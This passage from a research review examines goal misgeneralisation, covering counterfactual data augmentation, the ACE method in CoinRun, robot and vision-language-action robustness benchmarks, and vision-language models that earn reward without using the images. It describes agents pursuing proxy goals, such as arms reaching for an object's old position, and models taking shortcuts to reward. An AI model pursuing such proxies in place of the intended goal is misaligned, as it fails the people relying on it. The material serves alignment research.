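To test whether ignoring unnecessary inputs would be enough, Ding and colleagues also trained a version of SAC with a penalty on the first-layer weights of its networks. The penalty discourages the agent from using any input. It made the agent more robust to a distraction correlation but did not help with a composition correlation.

The difference makes sense because an agent that lifts cubes doesn't need to know their colour, so a penalty that makes it ignore colour does no harm. An agent that stacks a cube on a plate needs the positions of both, so it can't ignore either, and the only remedy is for it to see them in new combinations.

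Image filters seem to work much like this penalty, since both discourage the agent from relying on part of its input. Ding and colleagues name background augmentation as a typical remedy for distraction. The proxy goals in CoinRun and the corner mazes are closer to composition correlations, because an agent can't ignore walls it has to avoid. This parallel is an inference, since Ding and colleagues' experiment used no images. But their experiment tested the same remedy on both kinds of correlation, which the CoinRun experiments didn't do.

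Removing parts of RSC-SAC showed what each contributes. In the Behavior task, the full method scored 1.02:

- Without the learned model, the program swapped values in the state but kept the recorded next state and reward, and the score fell to 0.41.
- Without the causal graph, the model could use every input for every prediction, and the score fell to 0.51.
- Without the swaps, the score fell to 0.66.

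The version without a learned model resembles image augmentation, which also alters what the agent sees and keeps the recorded outcome. When a swap changes the situation itself, though, the recorded outcome is often wrong. An agent trained without any swaps still did far better than plain SAC, which scored 0.13, so part of the gain comes from something other than broken correlations. In Crossing, the three reduced versions scored between 0.87 and 0.96, and the full method scored 1.04.

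The share of edited data mattered too. With 1% of the data edited, the agent was as fragile as plain SAC. Shares from 20% to 70% worked well, but above 80% the agent got worse in both the original and the shifted environments.

### What the eight tasks leave out

The states in these tasks were short lists of numbers, from 12 in three of the driving tasks to 110 in Stack. One or a few of those numbers represent brightness or a cube's position, so a program can swap them directly, but no single pixel in an image corresponds to a cube's position. Ding and colleagues say they evaluated the method only on low-dimensional states, and suggest that generative models that can separate an image into its factors could extend it.

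The scores also measure only reward. In Stack, a low score could come from a wrong goal, such as carrying the cube to the side where the plate used to be, or from a failure of skill, such as an arm that freezes in an unfamiliar layout.

RSC-SAC also fits CoinRun less well than it appears to, because its network learns the reward from recorded experience. Ding and colleagues assume that the hidden cause influences the state but not the reward. This approach is reasonable for stacking, because the robot spends many steps with the cube somewhere else before it succeeds, so the recordings show that the cube has to be on the plate. In standard CoinRun, a network that has to predict the reward from as few inputs as possible could keep either the coin or the end wall as an input. If it kept the wall, swapping would produce thousands of edited steps that reward running past the coin.

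### Which parts are safe to swap?

Later methods mostly differ in how they decide what to swap. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns from kitchen recordings in which the microwave is always opened before the cabinet. The robot may learn to slide the cabinet open only when the microwave is open, and fail when the microwave is closed.

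Their method, CAIAC, swaps only the objects that the robot's action isn't affecting at that moment. It measures the influence of an action $A$ on the next state $S'_j$ of object $j$ by the mutual information

$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S=s),$$

which is zero if knowing the action would not help predict what happens to the object. While the arm slides the cabinet, the microwave's value is close to zero. The program can then replace the open microwave with a closed one from another moment, and the robot learns that it can slide the cabinet either way.

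CAIAC assumes that objects rarely influence one another except through the robot, which is plausible for a microwave and a cabinet but wrong for billiard balls. It also skips CoDA's final check on the new combination, because that check would apply the influence measure to a situation unlike its training data, where it is unreliable. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the new steps may be impossible.

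The microwave is a composition case, since a robot may have to open both. Swapping works because there are recordings of the microwave closed, from before the robot opened it. CoinRun has no equivalent recordings, because the coin stays at the right-hand end from the first step to the last.

In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimate which parts of the state influence the reward, then swap the other parts between recordings. Their full method also changes how the agent explores. They tested it on 39 control tasks, some with images as input, and report that it consistently learned better than existing methods.

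This criterion is sensible for speeding up learning, but it could backfire as a remedy for a wrong goal, because the estimate comes from the same data that misled the agent. If the program estimated that the wall influenced the reward and the coin did not, it would scramble the coin's position and leave the wall alone. The agent would then learn to ignore the coin even more. Cao and colleagues did not test this case.

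The problem is much easier when someone already knows which inputs are spurious. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), includes a test that adds spurious features to the pole-balancing task CartPole. Their agent, CausalPPO, ignores such features by construction, and it closed 99.8% to 100% of the performance gap. An agent can be built this way only if some earlier step has identified the features to ignore and the task can be done without them.

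### Generated alternatives

Generative models can produce whole alternative images, so they don't need the state as a list of objects. *Look Back* (2026) does this for Chrome Dino, a game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. It starts from a diffusion world model, a network that generates the next frame from earlier frames and the player's action. It then uses a technique from image generation to make the model generate what a particular moment would have looked like if the player had acted differently.

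The alternative frames keep the random events of the original and change only what follows from the action. Agents trained on these frames with the method in *Look Back* generally did better than those trained with the methods it was compared with.

*WhatIf* (2026) uses a graph of which objects act on which to generate alternative courses of events for robots that handle objects. A planner then evaluates the alternatives. According to the paper, an earlier method of this type relied on a correct causal simulator.

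Both systems vary the action, and no action in CoinRun moves the coin. Breaking the correlation would require asking the model what the level would look like with the coin on a ledge. A model trained on standard levels has never seen one, so its answer would be a guess, including its guess about whether the ledge pays. (Editing a robot's camera images with generative models raises similar questions, which come up below with robots.)

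### Moved coins without rewards

The methods so far keep the old levels and try to infer what would happen in new ones. Stuart Armstrong and four co-authors instead gave their agent levels with the coin moved and withheld the reward. They did this in *CoinRun*, the 2023 paper that measured how often a right-running agent hits a moved coin by accident.

The agent first trained in the usual way on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels where the coin could be anywhere. It moved mainly right, and the program saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level. The agent received no reward in these steps, which totaled at most 2,500. An algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from the first stage and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and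 the other for getting the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues call ACE proprietary and don't publish how it works, but they say it uses unlabelled data and diversification. They describe other diversification methods, including DivDis, which trains a single network with several outputs. Every output has to fit the labelled examples, and a penalty discourages the outputs from giving related answers on the unlabelled ones. On standard CoinRun levels, "reached the end" and "got the coin" are always true together, so those levels can't distinguish the two goals. If a level has the coin on a ledge instead, an image of the character at the bare wall fits only "reached the end", and the penalty is lower when the outputs disagree about that image.

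Filtered images of standard levels could not replace the moved coins here, because the two candidates would still agree on all of them.

ACE does not determine which of its two candidate reward functions is the intended one. Armstrong and colleagues tried two ways to handle this. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of both functions. For the other agent, a person chose one function after looking at a typical high-scoring image for each, which supplied one bit of information. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

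| Agent | What it received about levels with moved coins | Coin collected |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | Nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Unrewarded images | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | Unrewarded images and one human choice | 71.70% |

The scores come from 50,000 test levels, so the random choice of levels shifts them by only about 0.2 percentage points. They do not measure how much the result would vary across training runs.

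Armstrong and colleagues report that the ACE agent beat the random baseline by 16.20 points, more than four times the standard agent's lead of 3.63 points. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper doesn't separate levels where the agent died on the way from levels where it ran past the coin. In one illustrated level, the ACE agent goes back for a coin it has passed, while the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall.

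The prudent agent is the better measure of what unrewarded levels can do alone, because the other agent also received a person's answer about the goal. The prudent agent scored 9.92 points above the baseline. It may have scored lower than the other agent because collecting the coin ends the level, so an agent that wants both the wall and the coin would have to run to the wall first and then return.

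Someone also had to make the 50 levels, so the approach still depends on structural variation and removes only the need for new rewards. It also depends on what else differs in those levels, and here only the coin's position had changed. If the background had changed too, the algorithm might have offered "reach the coin in front of a familiar background" as one of its two candidates, and a person choosing between two pictures might not have noticed.

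Two of the five authors, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, list Aligned AI Limited as their affiliation, so the paper is partly a company's account of its own method. Without the algorithm, other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, although they could try DivDis or a similar published method instead. Armstrong and colleagues write that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation", but they report results only for CoinRun.

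## Does the same split appear in robots and in vision-language models?

Most of the evidence from robots comes from imitation learning, in which demonstrations replace the reward. A person steers a robot arm through a task several times, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce the recorded actions by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid o)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the collection of recorded observations $o$ and actions $a$. The formula contains no return, so the definition of a distinguishing level does not carry over directly. The nearest equivalent is a demonstration in which two goals call for different movements. Suppose a cup stands in an unusual place and the person reaches for it there. Every step of that reach contradicts "go to the usual place", whereas a reinforcement learner might get only one missing reward at the end of the episode. But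 a robot that only imitates does not explore, so someone has to record or generate every such case.

Failures are also harder to interpret. An arm that fails when the cup moves may be reaching for the old spot, or it may be reaching for the cup but failing to grasp it. Only two of the experiments below use a reward in training, one on a low-cost real arm and one with vision-language models.

### Varying one factor at a time

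In *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, Wang (2025) compared several kinds of variation on six simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and assembling parts. A program generated the training data from a few human demonstrations and always placed the objects at random on the table. Wang varied one further factor in the training data for each policy, then tested the policies with each factor varied in turn. The factors included camera position, lighting and table texture, which change only what the robot sees, and table height, which also changes where the arm has to go.

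The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks with 50 attempts each. The columns show what varied in training.

| Varied in the test | Nothing further | Camera | Lighting | Texture | Table height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 25 | 77 | 24 | 28 | 16 |
| Lighting | 56 | 28 | 76 | 45 | 63 |
| Texture | 12 | 8 | 16 | 75 | 18 |
| Table height | 50 | 17 | 53 | 39 | 73 |

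Varying one factor in training improved success on that factor but did little to help with the others. Varying the lighting left success at new table heights almost unchanged, and varying the texture lowered it. The table gives little support for Wang's conclusion that the factors reinforce one another. The largest gain on a factor that was not varied was from 56% to 63%, and varying the camera made the policies much worse at everything else. Training on data from several types of robot arm, which the table omits, helped slightly in three of the four tests.

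The objects' positions varied in all of the data, so these results don't show what that variation contributed. Wang's one reinforcement learning experiment doesn't separate the factors either, because it randomized cameras, lighting, object colours and table heights all at once. A policy trained with PPO in simulation grasped a cube with a real arm in 28% of attempts without this randomization and 44% with it.

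### When objects change places

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for vision-language-action models. Each task has 50 human demonstrations in nearly the same layout. Many models now succeed in over 90% of its tests. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one factor at a time in *LIBERO-PRO* to find out what those scores mean. One test changes the objects' colour, texture or size, another swaps their positions, and a third moves the task to a different table.

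Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, list the public scores of earlier models next to their own model's. These are average success rates over the four groups of tasks:

| Model | Objects look different | Objects exchange places | Different table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 0% | 68% |
| $\pi_0$ | 91% | 0% | 39% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96% | 21% | 53% |
| X-VLA | 79% | 1% | Not reported |
| RageVLA (smaller version) | 72% | 59% | 86% |

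The four earlier models mostly coped with objects that looked different but almost always failed when the objects changed places. In the examples Zhou and colleagues describe, the arm moved to where the object used to be. When they removed the object, the arm closed its gripper on empty air, and when they put a different object in the same place, the arm picked that up. This resembles the mouse that goes to the corner without the cheese, but the arm may instead have memorized a movement that it would repeat whatever the scene contained. These examples don't distinguish the two explanations.

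Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on demonstrations with rearranged objects. To move an object in a recording, they use the position and orientation (the pose) of the object and of the gripper:

$$\tilde T_{e} = \tilde T_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_e .$$

$T_e$ is the gripper's recorded pose and $T_o$ is the object's. $\tilde T_o$ is the object's new pose and $\tilde T_e$ is the matching gripper pose. The gripper therefore moves relative to the object exactly as it did in the human demonstration. A simulator replays each new movement, and the program keeps it only if the task succeeds. This produced 132,610 training recordings, almost all with the objects in new positions.

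RageVLA was trained without varying colours or textures, and it scores below the earlier models on only one test in the table, the one that changes appearance. On the long tasks in that test, its success rate fell to 45%, compared with 92% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Its strengths and weaknesses thus roughly match what varied in its training data.

RageVLA also differs from the other models in that a separate perception module gives it a list of objects and their positions. Singh and Kanjilal did not test the rearranged data without this module, so the gain may depend on both the data and the module. They report one training run per model size, entirely in simulation, in a company preprint.

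Giving each object in the list another object's position, while leaving the camera images unchanged, cut RageVLA's success rate from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the arm was following the listed positions. When only the object to be picked up was moved, by 28 cm along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 10.5%. Along the other axis, the rates were 49.5% and 7%.

### Where looks and layout don't divide neatly

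*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors for ten models, with less clear-cut results. The average drops below come from the paper's scores for each model.

| Factor | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 points |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 points |
| Sensor noise | 40 points |
| Layout of the objects | 30 points |
| Lighting | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points |
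| Background texture | 23 points |

Moving the camera reduced performance about twice as much as changing the layout, even though it left the objects, the physics and the task unchanged. A model has to translate positions in the image into arm movements, and a new viewpoint disrupts that translation. The drop is therefore mainly a loss of skill and gives little evidence of what the arm was trying to reach. The lighting figure also depends heavily on the cameras. Models with a camera on the robot's wrist mostly handled new lighting well, and the three largest drops occurred in models that had only a side view.

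The layout test adds objects to the table and moves the target. When Fei and colleagues tested these changes separately, the extra objects lowered success only slightly for five of the models, but moving the target lowered success considerably. They conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is.

The clearest evidence of a wrong goal comes from Fei and colleagues' changes to the instruction. With a blank instruction, one model did about as well as before on the tasks that involve picking up different objects. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named another object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. In training, the layout had always been enough to predict which object to fetch, so the models had little need to read the instruction.

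LIBERO-PRO has a similar test, but its published scores are less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the usual test program reads the instruction from a file name that does not change, so a model may be given the old instruction and marked as failing when it follows it. On this test, $\pi_{0.5}$ scores 1% on the leaderboard but scored 26% in an independent rerun with the new instruction.

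Changing the layout still tends to hurt 2026 models more than changing the lighting or background. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports drops of 1.6 points for lighting, 1.1 for background, 21.3 for layout and 78.8 for the camera. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded 98.3% of the time with new lighting and 82.1% with new layouts. On LIBERO-PRO, the policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded in 71.85% of tests with altered objects and 18.05% with objects in new positions.

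### The cup beside the bowl

Suppose a person teaches a robot to pick up a cup, and a bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of it. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, use an example like this to explain why a robot may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl. Let $c$ and $b$ be the positions of cup and bowl along the counter in centimetres, so that $b = c - 10$ in every demonstration. The person always reaches to $u = c$. The rule

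$$u = (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda\,(b+10)$$

then fits every demonstration perfectly, whatever the value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ the robot follows the cup, and with $\lambda = 1$ it goes to the spot 10 cm to the right of the bowl. If someone later moves the bowl by $\delta$, the robot misses the cup by $\lambda\delta$. Dai and colleagues prove the general version for linear policies, where correlated inputs allow infinitely many sets of weights that all reproduce the demonstrations.

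Recolouring the images changes neither $c$ nor $b$, so every value of $\lambda$ still fits. A random shift or crop moves the cup and the bowl by the same amount in the image, which preserves the gap between them. Moving both objects by the same amount to another part of the counter also preserves the gap.

If only the bowl is moved instead, to 20 cm from its usual place, and the person still reaches for the cup, a robot with $\lambda = 1$ would be wrong by 20 cm. In this simple model, one such demonstration is nearly enough, because if the person's reaches vary by about 3 cm, it determines $\lambda$ to within about $3/20 = 0.15$. A neural network should need more, because it has many more ways to fit the data, including treating the odd demonstration as an exception.

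An experiment with a real arm fits this expectation. In *RECON*, Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues (2024) taught the arm to put toast on a blue plate near a red bowl, with the plate and bowl in three arrangements. After four demonstrations, an ordinary imitation learner associated its movements with both the plate and the bowl, and did badly when the bowl moved. With more demonstrations it gradually learned to ignore the bowl, but it needed more than six to come close to the *RECON* method.

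Their method has the teacher attach a small tracking beacon to the plate and trains the network to recover the beacon's position from the images. The teacher also spends four seconds moving the bowl while the arm does nothing. This gives the robot 40 images of the moving bowl, each paired with a beacon reading, without further demonstrations. Four demonstrations took about 75 seconds in total with the beacon, compared with 66 seconds without it.

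CIVIL combines markers on the important objects with spoken descriptions of them. Software blacks out the rest of each training image, and the policy learns from what remains. A second network learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot needs no markers when it works alone. Dai and colleagues tested this on four real tasks with deliberate correlations. In one, the robot had to pick up a cup that always had a bowl in front of it during training but not always in testing. CIVIL did better than both comparison methods in all four.

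In another test of CIVIL, ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. After training on seven minutes of the resulting data, CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests, and ordinary imitation in about 40%. The other objects on the table stood in random places, so this study didn't plant a correlation. Much of the difference was in skill at picking up the cup, which always started in the same place. The robot trained by ordinary imitation failed to pick it up 48% of the time, and the robot trained with CIVIL failed 15% of the time.

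Neither study measured whether recolouring leaves the bowl's influence intact. Dai and colleagues tested a method that learns image features from random crops, flips and colour changes, but only in simulation, where they placed the irrelevant objects at random. After training on blocks at the sides of the table, that method picked up a block from the middle less than 20% of the time, while CIVIL almost always succeeded.

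### Painting objects in and out

CIVIL's blacked-out images show that changing the picture can keep a robot from relying on a misleading cue when someone knows which object to hide. The robot can safely ignore the bowl because, unlike the walls in a maze, it has no part in the task. Dai and colleagues also use ordinary image software to paint over the markers so that the robot doesn't learn to depend on them.

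A generative image model could go further and replace the bowl with bare counter, or paint it in a random place. By the equation above, this should work as well as moving the real bowl, as long as the person's movement did not depend on the bowl. If the person steered around it, the recorded movement would look strange in the edited scene. The edit would also have to be consistent across frames and cameras, since the robot could still infer where the bowl had been from a leftover shadow.

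Painting the cup in a new place would create a worse problem, because the picture would show the cup on the right while the recorded arm reached to the left. The program would also have to generate a new movement, as Singh and Kanjilal do in simulation. Repainting only the tabletop would be a form of visual domain randomization and should help mainly with new tabletops. These predictions come from the cup-and-bowl model, and no robot experiment supports them here.

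### Mass, friction and delays

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so a controller trained on only one set of physics values may push too hard or let go too late. Engineers therefore randomly vary the simulator's physics during training, a method called dynamics randomization. Wang names a mismatch in dynamics as one of the remaining gaps between the simulated and real arms, alongside a larger visual gap.

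Suppose a robot has to slide a block to a mark on a table. A block that leaves the gripper at speed $v$ slides a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At half a metre per second it slides 6.4 cm if $\mu = 0.2$ and 3.2 cm if $\mu = 0.4$. Training with random friction teaches the robot to adjust its push. But if the mark is always at the left edge of the table, "push the block to the left edge" earns the full reward at every value of $\mu$, just as running right would on CoinRun floors of varying friction.

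However, the goal can depend on physics. If the robot has to put the heavier of two boxes on the lower shelf and the heavier box is always red, it can learn to look for red. Drawing the weights independently of the colours would penalize that proxy, although the robot would need to lift the boxes to tell which is heavier. Random delays could expose a robot that lets go of a cup after a fixed number of steps instead of when the cup is in place.

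### Vision-language models that earn reward without looking

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and developers increasingly train them with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Same Reward, Different Skills* whether this training teaches the models to use the images. They trained the models with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format.

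They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems and tested it with the real diagrams. Its accuracy rose 23.8 points from 17.5%. When they replaced every training diagram with a plain grey image, accuracy still rose 12.5 points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey images produced 78% of the gain from training on real ones. The models evidently learned ways of answering that don't depend on seeing the training diagrams.

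Training on real images can even reduce a model's ability to read them. In two longer runs with the smaller model, accuracy on the geometry problems rose to about 44%, while success at finding named points in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues then designed questions that a model can't answer without the image. In one scene, eight labelled points lie on a coordinate grid, and the question asks for the $x$-coordinate of the lowest point. The lowest point is K8, at $(-1,-1)$, so the answer is $-1$. A second version moves K8 to $(6,-1)$ and keeps the same question, so the answer becomes 6. In other pairs of scenes, a different point becomes the lowest, or the picture changes without affecting the answer.

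The larger model trained on 2,880 questions about scenes with 8 or 12 points, then took a test on new scenes with 20. The results are for questions that describe a point only by its relation to the others:

| Training | Accuracy on 20-point scenes |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| Real images, 30 steps | 74.0% |
| Real images, 100 steps | 87.5% |

Models trained on grey images for 30 steps gained almost nothing on this test, even though the test used real images. A third group trained on real images with captions that contained the answers. These models earned nearly the full reward in training but gained only 12 points on the test, which had no captions, compared with 32 for the models that had to use the images. The captions were an easy alternative to the images, much like the heavily marked dish in the cheese maze.

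Moving K8 is closer to structural randomization than to image augmentation because it changes which answer earns the reward, whereas a grey image changes only what the model sees. But the experiment did not include crops or colour filters, and a grey image removes information the model needs, which a well-chosen filter would not. The models also learned a shortcut to an answer rather than a different goal, so the parallel with CoinRun is loose.

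Ye and colleagues also mixed the new questions with ordinary ones, a rough counterpart to moving the coin in a share of CoinRun's levels. After 30 steps, accuracy on 20-point scenes fell by 1 point with ordinary questions only. It rose by 27.5 points when a third of the questions were new and by 33 when all of them were. Training only on the new questions lowered accuracy on held-out ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%, while the one-third mixture scored 51.9%. They ran each mixture once and tried no share between zero and a third.
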